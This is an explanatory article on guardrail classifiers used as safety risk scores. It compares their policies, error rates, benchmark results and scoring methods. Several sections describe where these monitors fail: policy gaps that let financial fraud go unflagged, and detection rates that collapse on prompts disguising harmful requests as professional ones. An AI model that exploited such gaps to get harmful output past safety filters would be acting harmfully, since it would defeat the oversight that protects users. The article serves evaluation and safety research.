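# Guardrail classifiers as safety risk scores: reliability, disagreement and comparison across guardrails

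## What guardrail classifiers are and how they came to measure safety

A guardrail classifier, or guardrail for short, is a model that labels a piece of text safe or unsafe under a written policy. The text is usually a user's request to a chat assistant or the assistant's response. The guardrail is usually a language model too, fine-tuned for this task. Companies place guardrails around chat assistants to keep harmful text from reaching users.

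Researchers have since used the same classifiers to measure safety. Measuring how often a language model, called the target model, produces harmful text requires labeling thousands of its outputs, which a guardrail can do quickly and cheaply. Some researchers also use the probability that the guardrail assigns to "unsafe" to measure how risky each output is. This number between 0 and 1 is called the risk score.

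### How Llama Guard works

Meta published Llama Guard in December 2023, and later guardrails have mostly kept its design. Before then, developers who wanted to filter an assistant could use tools made for moderating online content, such as the Perspective API or OpenAI's moderation service. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, objected that these tools did not distinguish a user's requests from an assistant's answers, and that each enforced one fixed policy that outsiders could not change. They instead fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and put the policy in its input.

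That input has four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the safety policy, the conversation, and the required format of the answer. The policy is a numbered list of harm categories, with a plain description of what is acceptable and unacceptable in each. The model first generates one word, "safe" or "unsafe". If the word is "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The risk score comes from the probability of that first word, a method Meta kept in *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

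Inan and colleagues illustrate the format with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from the zoo. If the instruction is to classify the user's message, the correct label is "safe", because the question breaks no rule. If the instruction is to classify the assistant's message, the correct label is "unsafe", with the code for criminal planning, and only this label describes the assistant's behaviour.

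To train Llama Guard, Meta's team took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, had an internal Llama model write both compliant and refusing responses, and asked Meta's red team (staff who probe models for harmful behaviour) to label the results. This gave 13,997 prompt-response pairs, a quarter of which they held back for testing. The red team assigned 4,292 responses to criminal planning but only 96 to suicide and self-harm. In some training examples, the team also deleted violated categories from the policy and changed the label to "safe", to teach the model to apply only the categories in its input. An "unsafe" label from Llama Guard therefore means that the response is unsafe under the policy supplied, and the same response can be safe under a shorter policy.

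Meta tested Llama Guard using the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when a classifier ranks unsafe text above safe text. Llama Guard scored 0.953 on Meta's held-out responses, against 0.769 for OpenAI's classifier. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's classifier scored slightly higher, at 0.856 against 0.847 for Llama Guard. Each classifier did better on data labelled under its own maker's policy.

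### Prompts and responses

Filtering prompts and filtering responses are both useful in a product. According to Meta's model card for the fourth version, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, prompt filtering catches problems before the assistant writes anything, while response filtering gives the assistant a chance to answer a bad request well. In some of Meta's internal tests, prompt filtering reduced violations more than response filtering did, but it also increased refusals more.

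Measuring a target model's safety requires labels on its responses, because the share of unsafe prompts describes only the users or the researcher who wrote the test set. A guardrail such as Llama Guard 3 classifies a response in the context of its prompt, as mozilla.ai explains in its documentation page *Llama Guard*. Responses are harder than prompts for most guardrails to classify. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guardrails on a benchmark of 5,000 exchanges and computed F1, which combines false alarms and missed harms into one figure, with 100% as the best score. The average F1 was 75.8% on prompts and 70.5% on final responses.

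### The open families

Several companies and institutes now publish guardrails that anyone can download. Most of the sizes and years below come from Wu and colleagues' list.

| Family | Maker | Versions, with size in billions of parameters | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 1 (7), 2 (8), 3 (1, 8, and 11 for images), 4 (12) | 2023–2025 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 1 for text (2, 9, 27), 2 for images (4) | 2024–2025 |
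| WildGuard | Ai2 | one version (7) | 2024 |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | first release (2, 8), now 4.1 (8) | 2024–2026 |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | one generation (0.6, 4, 8) | 2025 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 in the version that Wu and colleagues tested | 2025 |

Guardrail classifiers have been replaced more slowly than chat models. Llama Guard 4 is still the newest of Meta's series in late 2026. Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August, was the company's first model with open weights since Llama 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) introduced Google's ShieldGemma 2 as an image checker, so it does not replace the 2024 text models, which Google DeepMind's overview page, *ShieldGemma 2*, still lists. Granite Guardian is the exception, as IBM replaced version 3.3 with 4.1 in the spring of 2026. But a newer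 version is not always a better safety classifier. In the results that IBM (2026) published with 4.1, F1 on unfamiliar safety data fell from 0.81 to 0.79, while most other abilities improved.

The families also differ in what they output. WildGuard gives three yes-or-no verdicts at once, on whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal and whether the response is harmful. Qwen3Guard has a middle level, "Controversial", between safe and unsafe, as mozilla.ai notes in its page *Qwen3Guard*. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a policy that the user writes, and can explain its decision. Anyone who wants a single number from each must first choose how to convert these outputs into one.

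### Blocking, labelling and optimising

Meta built Llama Guard for blocking. A guardrail used this way sits between the user and the assistant, and the operator sets a threshold, the risk score above which the system counts a text as unsafe. If customers complain about refusals of harmless requests, the operator raises the threshold. Some guardrails, such as the streaming variant of Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, can stop a response while the assistant is still writing it.

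To block unsafe text, a guardrail only has to score it higher than safe text most of the time, and the exact values hardly matter. If a supplier squared every risk score, the operator could move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 and block exactly the same texts. The area under the precision-recall curve would not change, since it depends only on the ranking. The results Inan and colleagues reported when they introduced Llama Guard are therefore good evidence that it ranks text well, but no evidence that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm.

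A safety evaluation uses the guardrail as a labeller. The researcher sends a fixed set of prompts to the target model, runs the guardrail over the responses and reports the share it labelled unsafe. If the prompts are attacks, papers often call that share the attack success rate. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) lists both real-time moderation and the assessment of generated outputs as uses for its models. In a product, a false alarm denies one user one answer, but in an evaluation it raises the published unsafe rate, and people who use that figure cannot see the error in it.

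Comparisons between target models also require the guardrail to err equally often on each model's responses. Wu and colleagues split their benchmark by the family of models that wrote the responses. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 62.0% on responses from Qwen3 models and 51.2% on those from Gemma 4 models, while the original Llama Guard did worse on the Qwen3 responses (31.1%) than on the Gemma 4 ones (40.9%). If the two sets of responses had differed only in how much unsafe text they contained, both guardrails' F1 would have moved in the same direction. At least one of the guardrails must therefore make errors at different rates depending on which model family wrote the text.

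The most demanding use of a guardrail classifier is as a risk function, which assigns a risk score to every prompt and response. An algorithm then measures, bounds or reduces that score. Qwen describes training a target model by reinforcement learning with a safety signal from Qwen3Guard. IBM tested Granite Guardian 4.1 on choosing the best of several candidate outputs. Other procedures aim to guarantee, for instance, that the average risk score of a system's outputs will stay below 0.05.

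A guarantee of that sort depends on the values themselves. Squaring every score would make no difference to a filter if its threshold were squared too, but it would turn a risk of 0.2 into 0.04 and could bring a system under the limit without any change in its output. Choosing among candidates needs only the ranking, but an algorithm that searches fifty responses for the lowest score can select a harmful one that the guardrail has missed. The more responses it searches, the more the guardrail's errors matter, and an error rate estimated on ordinary text may no longer apply.

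### Counting the errors

Testers measure how often a guardrail is wrong by comparing its output with a reference label, which is the label they treat as correct. Reference labels normally come from people, who don't always agree. Padhi and colleagues had three annotators label every sample, and agreement on responses ranged from 0.67 for jailbreaking to 0.88 for unethical behaviour. Wu and colleagues instead took the majority vote of three large language models, and used human annotators when no model in the majority could support its label with an exact quotation.

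Reference labels make it possible to calculate two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of truly safe outputs that the guardrail flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of truly unsafe outputs that it does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate. The flag rate is the share of all outputs that the guardrail labels unsafe. Evaluations can report it easily because it needs no reference labels.

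A guardrail's flag rate can be far from the true share of unsafe outputs, as Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 show. On English responses in Meta's in-house test set, the guardrail caught 69% of unsafe outputs and flagged 11% of safe ones, averaged over harm categories. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical set of 2,000 outputs from a target model, 100 of which are actually unsafe.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
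|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 209 | 1,691 | 1,900 |
| Total | 278 | 1,722 | 2,000 |

The true rate of unsafe outputs is 5%. The flag rate is 278 out of 2,000, or 13.9%, and three quarters of the flags are false alarms. With p for the true share of unsafe outputs, the general relation is

flag rate = p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

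When unsafe outputs are rare, the last term dominates. If the developers cut the target model's unsafe outputs by a factor of five, to 20 of the 2,000, the expected flag rate would fall from 13.9% to 11.6%. A reader who saw only those two rates would conclude that the work had achieved very little. Even a target model with no unsafe outputs would have an expected flag rate of 11%.

A guardrail's error rates depend on the prompts it is tested on, so a researcher can't look them up once and correct for them in every dataset. The documentation page *WildGuard*, also from mozilla.ai, reports that guardrail's false-positive rate on two collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The rate is 1.2% on XSTest and 78.9% on OR-Bench. Llama Guard 3's rates are 2.8% and 12.6%, respectively. A researcher who tested only on XSTest would have chosen WildGuard as the more lenient of the two,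 but on OR-Bench it flags about six times as many harmless prompts as Llama Guard 3.

A reported risk of 5% may be a flag rate, which depends on a threshold, or an average of risk scores. A hundred outputs that all score 0.05 have the same average as five that score 1 and ninety-five that score 0, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of the first group and five of the second. Neither the flag rate nor the average directly measures the share of outputs that a careful person would call harmful. With the error rates in the table above, a flag rate of 5% could not occur. A reader also can't tell from the 5% alone whether a different guardrail would give a similar figure for the same outputs.

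## Choosing a guardrail whose policy fits the harm being measured

A guardrail detects harm only as its policy defines it, so choosing one starts with its list of harm categories. Recent versions of Llama Guard follow a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Meta added a fourteenth category for abuse of code interpreters. ShieldGemma has four policies, on sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. Ai2 built WildGuard's training data around four broad classes of harm (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses) with 13 subcategories, according to the *WildGuard* paper.

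| Harm | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | Non-violent crimes | No category | Malicious uses |
| Hate speech | Hate | Hate speech | Harmful language |
| Bullying | No category of its own | Harassment | Harmful language |
| Exposure of personal data | Privacy | No category | Privacy |
| False information about voting | Elections | No category | Misinformation |
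| Specialised medical or legal advice | Specialized advice | No category | No category |

Suppose a target model explains how to phone pensioners, pose as their bank and persuade them to transfer their savings. Llama Guard 4 should flag this response, because Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fraud and scams among non-violent crimes. WildGuard should flag it too, since fraud is one of its subcategories. ShieldGemma may well not flag it. Google's *Model Page* defines dangerous content as content that harms oneself or others, but the examples are firearms, explosives, terrorism and suicide, and the harassment policy concerns abuse aimed at an individual. A low ShieldGemma score would be consistent with that policy, but a researcher who read it as a measure of fraud risk would wrongly report that the target model was safe.

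Llama Guard's policy is also broader than many people's idea of harm. It counts specialised financial, medical and legal advice as unsafe, so a target model that gives sound advice on a tax return can get a higher flag rate. The guardrail also may not be able to classify every category in its policy reliably. Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, which an 8-billion-parameter classifier may not have.

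### Rewriting the policy

ShieldGemma, like Llama Guard, takes its policy as input, so a researcher can add a missing category such as fraud. ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, so adding a fraud policy would require one more query per response. Its developers use the highest probability across policies as the overall score.

There is some evidence that a guardrail can apply definitions of harm other than its own. *ShieldGemma* (2024) tested Google's guardrail on OpenAI's moderation dataset, replacing Google's definitions with OpenAI's, including those for self-harm. The 9-billion-parameter model reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.907, against 0.856 for OpenAI's own classifier. But most of OpenAI's categories resembled the harms ShieldGemma had learned in training, so the result is weaker evidence for fraud, which does not resemble them. Google also warns that the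 model is highly sensitive to how the user words the safety principles.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that developers usually train and test a guardrail under a single policy, which leaves its behaviour under other policies unknown. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested models on the same images under different policies and found that those good at spotting risky images often failed to change their decision when the policy changed. Some newer guardrails aim to fix this. *SingGuard* (2026), for example, was trained on examples whose labels change with the policy, so that a user can narrow, expand or replace its default list of more than 80 risk types. With older guardrails, a researcher who rewrites the policy should treat the result as a new, untested classifier.

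### Misses outside the policy

The gap in ShieldGemma's policy is clear in test results. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected over 150 real policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media, and extracted more than 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule, and a second step rewrote these into safe examples on the same topic. The reference label therefore records whether a model was told to write a violating or a safe example, so some labels may be wrong. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on the resulting set of more than 100,000 examples.

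They report recall, the share of truly unsafe examples that a guardrail flags, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate. They also report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are correct. If a test set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, as this one roughly does, the false-positive rate follows from the other two figures:

false-positive rate = (2 × recall ÷ F1) − 1 − recall.

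The table gives the results for finance, a domain that covers fraud, insider trading and money laundering. The last column comes from this formula.

| Guardrail | Recall | F1 | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1.0% | 1.9% | about 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.0% | 49.6% | about 49% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.6% | 58.5% | about 47% |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.1% | 86.5% | about 1% |
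| Granite Guardian 3B | 86.0% | 90.4% | about 4% |

ShieldGemma caught 1% of the unsafe finance examples, compared with 30% of the unsafe social media messages. Llama Guard has a category for financial crime, but it flagged safe and unsafe finance examples at similar rates, so it did little better than chance. This is likely because it also bans specialised financial advice, and the safe examples discuss finance in detail too. Llama Guard 4's implied false-positive rate is 67% in law, where the same ban applies, which is about equal to its recall there. The false-positive rate is only 7% in the service-company part of the human resources domain.

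Results also varied widely between categories within a domain. On rules taken from Instagram's policies, the average F1 across all guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Llama Guard's average on these rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, mostly because later versions covered more harms. On hate speech, however, the fourth version scored slightly lower than the third (0.734 against 0.777), so a researcher who measures only hate speech would gain nothing by upgrading from the third to the fourth.

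### What a ranking by recall leaves out

In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guardrails on 79,331 samples from four public datasets, of which 54.7% were unsafe. They sorted the samples into eight categories, including violence, threats, profanity and health misinformation. An earlier collection of 40 datasets, GuardBench by Bassani and Sanchez (2024), had no common set of categories. Harsh and colleagues ranked the guardrails by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than flagging safe content.

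The 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard came first with a recall of 84.0%. The two largest models came near the bottom, with Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) catching 33.3% of unsafe samples and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) catching 24.9%. Size did not correlate significantly with recall across the 14 models.

But a guardrail that flagged everything would rank first by recall, at 100%, and seventh by F1, at 0.71 on these data. The published recall and precision figures imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about 46% of the safe samples, against 11% for Llama Guard 4 and 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Qwen3Guard also ranks first only because Harsh and colleagues counted its middle label, "Controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted the label as safe, Qwen3Guard's recall would have fallen to 46.8%, placing it tenth, and its precision would have risen from 68.8% to 89.1%.

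Some apparent misses occur because the guardrail's policy doesn't cover the harm being measured. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent samples but only 12% of the profane ones, and profanity is not in its policy. However, it also caught only 33% of hate speech, which its policy does cover, so policy differences don't explain all the misses.

The reference labels are another weak point. About 85% of the samples, including all the safe ones, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text fragments from the web. Harsh and colleagues labelled a fragment unsafe if the Perspective API gave it a toxicity score above 0.5. Raising that cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the unsafe share of the benchmark from 90.6% to 24.5% and Qwen3Guard's F1 from 0.82 to 0.49, although the model's answers had not changed. The order of the leading models stayed the same, so the ranking is less sensitive to the cutoff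 than the scores are. However, the ranking covers only prompts, so it is little evidence of how well these guardrails judge a target model's responses.

### The direction of error

Two guardrails with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. To show this, *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) used about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, half of them harmful and half benign. It ran four guardrails and six general-purpose language models on the same items, and added three more general models for reference. It left a benchmark of everyday moral judgements out of the guardrails' evaluation because their policies were never meant to cover it. One of the four guardrails, Aegis, is NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Llama Guard.

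| Model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

All four guardrails raised fewer false alarms than the average general model and were better calibrated on average. But ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed a third. Hu links ShieldGemma's misses to its policy because the model failed to flag most of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm. The general models varied far more. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of benign items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54% of harmful ones.

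Which guardrail is best depends on how common harm is and how much a miss matters. Hu expresses this as an expected cost:

cost = (1 − p) × false-positive rate + p × λ × false-negative rate,

where p is the share of harmful items and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu applied the formula to the general models, but it works equally well for the guardrails in the table. If 5% of items are harmful and both errors count the same, ShieldGemma (0.061) and Llama Guard 3 (0.063) cost about half as much as WildGuard (0.130). If a miss is ten times worse, WildGuard becomes the cheapest at 0.179, and ShieldGemma is the most expensive of the four at 0.287.

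These rates are limited evidence about target models because most of the items are prompts or single statements, and only BeaverTails consists entirely of prompt-response pairs. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage, because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks that share their names.

### Why a leaderboard position may not carry over

Overlap between training and test data is common because guardrail developers draw on a small pool of public data. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard were all trained on prompts from the same Anthropic dataset. A model trained on test items, or on similar ones, can score well without being able to classify unfamiliar text accurately.

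*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for this effect by testing ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. All nine guardrails in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate on public prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

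These gaps come partly from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in Young's two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guardrail that called everything safe would have been right on 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one. Young also reports accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so we can estimate the share of harmful prompts each guardrail caught in each set. Qwen3Guard's share fell from about 91% on the public set to about 30% on the new one, and WildGuard's fell from about 85% to 38%. Llama Guard 3 8B's share fell only from about 22% to 19%, so nearly all of its 26-point drop in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts.

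The fall for the two leading guardrails is therefore real, but its cause is uncertain. Young notes that the data can't prove that the models had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts hid harmful requests behind professional pretexts, so they may just be harder to classify. There were also few of them, and Young chose attack styles that seemed likely to succeed. Young recommends choosing guardrails by the size of the gap, which would favour Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. That model caught only half of the harmful prompts overall and wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones, so its small gap mainly reflects poor results on both sets.

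A later study, *GuardNet* (2026), reports an even sharper drop for protectai-v2, a small detector of attacks on language models. The detector's F1 was 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts. The paper attributes this to memorisation, though the detector's policy may also have contributed. The unseen prompts came from JailbreakBench, which contains many plain harmful requests, and a detector trained to find injected instructions would not be expected to flag those.

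Developers' own tests can mislead in the same way. On Meta's internal set of English responses, Llama Guard 3 had a false-positive rate of 4.0% and missed 6.9% of unsafe responses. On Hu's items, its false-positive rate was similar, at 4.8%, but its miss rate was five times as high. Meta's test set follows the same list of hazards as Llama Guard 3, which gives the guardrail the same kind of advantage that the first Llama Guard had on Meta's data.

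### Coverage first, direction second, average F1 last

Policy coverage should come first because later corrections can't recover the information that is missing without it. A flag rate is useful only if it rises when the target model produces more harm. For every percentage point of additional unsafe output, the flag rate rises by recall minus the false-positive rate. A 10-point increase in fraudulent output would raise the flag rate by about 7.6 points with WildGuard's figures for finance, but would lower it slightly with ShieldGemma's.

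To check coverage, a researcher should compare the harm being measured with the definitions of the guardrail's categories, because the category names can be vague. The researcher should also look for categories that the study doesn't need. For example, someone testing a medical assistant with Llama Guard may want to delete "Specialized advice" from the policy, then check on a few labelled examples that the guardrail follows the change.

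The next consideration is whether a guardrail errs towards misses or false positives, because this determines what a reported rate can support. Suppose that 5% of a target model's outputs are unsafe and that Hu's error rates apply. The expected flag rate would be 7.8% with Llama Guard 3, 16.9% with WildGuard and 6.1% with ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma comes closest to the true 5%, but only because its misses and false positives nearly cancel out. It would find just half of the unsafe outputs, and most of its flags would be wrong. A low miss rate matters most for a claim that a system rarely produces harm, since an insensitive guardrail makes any system look safe. When the goal is to find the few harmful outputs in a large and mostly safe set, a low false-positive rate matters more, because people have to review every flag.

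Average F1 is the least useful of the three. It doesn't show whether a guardrail tends to miss harmful content or flag safe content, it depends on how many unsafe items the test set contains, and it can hide a complete failure on one harm. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion one, at 0.485 against 0.423. But in finance, the smaller model's recall and implied false-positive rate were both about 45%, the same as flagging 45% of items at random. Flagging half of all items at random would have given an F1 of about 0.5, higher than either version's average. Small differences in F1 may also be within the noise of the labels. When Ai2 had three people label each response in WildGuard's test set as harmful or not, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

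It is also reasonable to compare guardrails by average F1 first and by policy second. F1 measures what a guardrail does, which can differ from what its developers intended when they wrote the policy. Llama Guard's policy lists fraud, but the guardrail did poorly on finance, so a researcher who chose by policy alone could have picked it over a better classifier. Averaging over many datasets also reduces the influence of any one dataset's quirks. When researchers don't know in advance which harms a target model will produce, good results across a wide range of harms are more useful than a policy that exactly matches one harm.

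Breaking the results down by category answers most of this objection, because recall and false-positive rate on the relevant harm directly measure how well a guardrail covers it. Kang and colleagues report this breakdown for many harms, but few other comparisons do. If several guardrails list the harm and nobody has published their error rates on it, average F1 may be the best evidence available until the researcher has labelled some of the target model's own responses.

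## Getting a risk score out of a guardrail

Most guardrails print a label, so a researcher who wants a risk score has to read it from the probabilities behind the label. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw value called a logit. The higher the logit, the likelier the token. If the guardrail gives its verdict straight away, getting the score takes four steps:

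1. Fill in the developer's official template with the policy, the prompt and the response, and end the text where the verdict should begin.
2. Run the model once over this text without generating anything (a single forward pass).
3. Take the logits of the label tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe", at the position of the verdict.
4. Convert these logits into probabilities that add up to 1, ignoring all other tokens.

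With z for a logit, the last step is

risk score = exp(z_unsafe) ÷ (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe)).

If "safe" has a logit of 2.0 and "unsafe" has 0.5, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1.65, and the risk score is 1.65 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.18. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same score.

### Reading the right token

According to Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, users can get the "unsafe" probability by taking the probability of the first token. Taken literally, this method would give a score of 0.99 to a response that the guardrail labels "safe" with 99% probability. The researcher needs the probability of "unsafe", whichever label the guardrail prints.

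The first token a guardrail generates may not be its verdict. Llama Guard 3 writes a blank line before "safe" or "unsafe", as LuisVasquezBSC pointed out in *Tutorial*. The tutorial's code adds that blank line to the end of the input so that the next token is the verdict. The code returns a risk score of 0.00004 for a harmless exchange about stopping a process in Linux.

Step 4 can hide a mistake of this kind. Suppose a researcher reads the probabilities at the blank line, where "safe" has 0.0003 and "unsafe" has 0.0001. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a risk score of 0.25, which looks reasonable. The researcher can catch the error by adding up the label probabilities before rescaling. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that this sum is typically close to 1 at the correct position. Here it would be 0.0004. The same check helps when a program processes texts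 of different lengths in one batch, because the last position of a shorter text may be padding.

Some of the missing probability may also belong to other spellings of a label, such as "yes" for "Yes". For Granite Guardian, Padhi and colleagues look at the 20 most likely tokens, ignore capitalization and spaces, and add up the probabilities of all tokens containing "yes" and all those containing "no". They then rescale the two totals. If no "yes" token is among the 20, the risk score is exactly 0, even though the guardrail gave "yes" a small probability. Padhi and colleagues note that searching the whole vocabulary instead avoids these zeros.

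### How the recipe differs by family

| Family | Verdict tokens | Where the verdict is |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | safe, unsafe | At the start, after a blank line in version 3 |
| ShieldGemma | Yes, No | At the start, with one run per policy |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | Yes, No | At the start, with one run per risk definition |
| WildGuard | yes, no | In three fields, the last of which is for the response |
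| Qwen3Guard | Safe, Controversial, Unsafe | After the word "Safety:" |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | SAFE, VIOLATION | After the reasoning, in mozilla.ai's version |

Google designed ShieldGemma to be scored this way, according to its *model card*. The template contains a question about whether the text violates one principle and an instruction to start with "Yes" or "No" before explaining the answer. The explanation can't affect the score because it comes after the verdict.

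ShieldGemma has separate templates for prompts and responses, and using the wrong one gives a score for the wrong question. mozilla.ai's documentation page *ShieldGemma* describes code that inserts a user's prompt and has ShieldGemma judge whether it violates the policy. If a researcher gave this code a target model's response instead, ShieldGemma would judge the response as a user's request.

Google's formula also has two optional settings:

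risk score = (exp(LL(Yes) ÷ T) + α) ÷ (exp(LL(Yes) ÷ T) + exp(LL(No) ÷ T) + 2α),

where LL is the logarithm of a token's probability. A temperature T above 1 and a positive α both pull scores towards 0.5. With T at 1 and α at 0, the values behind Google's published results, the formula is the same as the one above. If α were 0.1 instead, a response with a "Yes" probability of 0.02 and a "No" probability of 0.98 would score 0.10.

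WildGuard writes three verdicts in a fixed order, ending with whether the response is harmful. To score the response, the researcher has to let the model write the first two answers, then read "yes" and "no" in the third field. The score therefore depends partly on the first two answers. mozilla.ai's *WildGuard* code instead fails an exchange if either the request or the response is harmful. If a target model refused 100 harmful requests and WildGuard correctly labelled every request as harmful, this code would fail all 100 exchanges.

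The "score" a software library returns may be a token probability or a fixed number assigned to the model's label. In mozilla.ai's library, the score for *ShieldGemma* is the probability of "Yes", while the score for *Qwen3Guard* is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the label the model prints. The library returns only a verdict for *Llama Guard* and *gpt-oss-safeguard*.

### Taking the worst of several policies

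Using the highest of ShieldGemma's policy scores as its overall score raises the false-positive rate. If each of four policies wrongly flags 3% of safe outputs and these errors are independent, the overall false-positive rate is 1 − 0.97⁴, or 11.5%. It would be 3% if all four policies flagged the same outputs, and 12% if no two flagged the same output. To keep the overall rate at 3% with independent errors, the researcher would need thresholds at which each policy flags only 0.76% of safe outputs.

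Adding a policy can raise an output's highest score but never lower it, and a mean score over six policies isn't comparable with one over four. Google trained ShieldGemma on six types of harm but published results for four. Llama Guard avoids this problem because it considers all its categories in one run. Inan and colleagues also ran it with a single category in the policy to get a score for each type of harm, but taking the highest of those scores would again make the result depend on which categories were included.

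### What to do with "Controversial"

Qwen3Guard gives a response three probabilities, for example 0.45 for "Safe", 0.35 for "Controversial" and 0.20 for "Unsafe", so getting a risk score requires a rule for turning them into one number.

| Rule | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Count "Controversial" as unsafe (strict) | 0.55 |
| Count "Controversial" as safe (loose) | 0.20 |
| Count "Controversial" as half unsafe | 0.375 |
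| Use the printed label, as mozilla.ai's library does | 0 |

The guardrail would print "Safe" because that is the most likely of the three labels, but its probability is below 0.5, so the strict score is above 0.5. A flag rate based on strict scores can therefore differ from one based on printed labels.

The way Alibaba's team made the "Controversial" label gives little support for counting it as half unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), they split the training data in two and trained a stricter and a more permissive model on each half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example "Controversial" where the two disagreed. The label therefore covers borderline cases, whose number depends on the mixes the team chose, and doesn't mean that half of such outputs are harmful.

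The choice of rule can change the results a lot. On prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 was 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. On NVIDIA's Aegis prompts, strict mode scored higher, at 91.4% compared with 76.0% in loose mode. The differences on responses were much smaller, at most 2.4 points on any of the seven test sets for the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

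The report's headline average of 90.0% on English prompts uses whichever mode was better on each test set. The same figures give an average of 86.2% for strict mode alone and 86.3% for loose mode alone, both below the 87.0% of PolyGuard-Qwen, a competing guardrail. A researcher measuring a target model has no reference labels to show which mode is better, so they should choose a mode before seeing the results.

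### Guardrails that reason first

Some guardrails write out their reasoning before the verdict. This can make their labels more accurate, but it usually makes their risk scores worse. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which writes about 238 tokens per verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were pinned at zero or one. When Na set the threshold so that the guardrail flagged only 1% of safe items, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall.

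Na's own guardrail, ResponseGuard, gives a probability in a single pass without reasoning. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 4.3%. Rescaling its scores with a single temperature reduced this error to 1.5%.

Reasoning pushes scores to the extremes because the verdict's probability depends on the text before it. If the guardrail has just written that a response explains how to build a bomb, "unsafe" is almost certain to come next, even if the case was doubtful at first. Chegini and colleagues observed this by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless input, the probability rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. It also rose on average across the harmless inputs that the models ended up flagging.

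A threshold can't separate a harmless response from a harmful one if both score 1.00. Chegini and colleagues tested a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on nine safety datasets, with and without reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model detected 40.0% of unsafe items without reasoning and 13.8% with reasoning. The model was the same in both conditions, which is good evidence that reasoning caused the drop.

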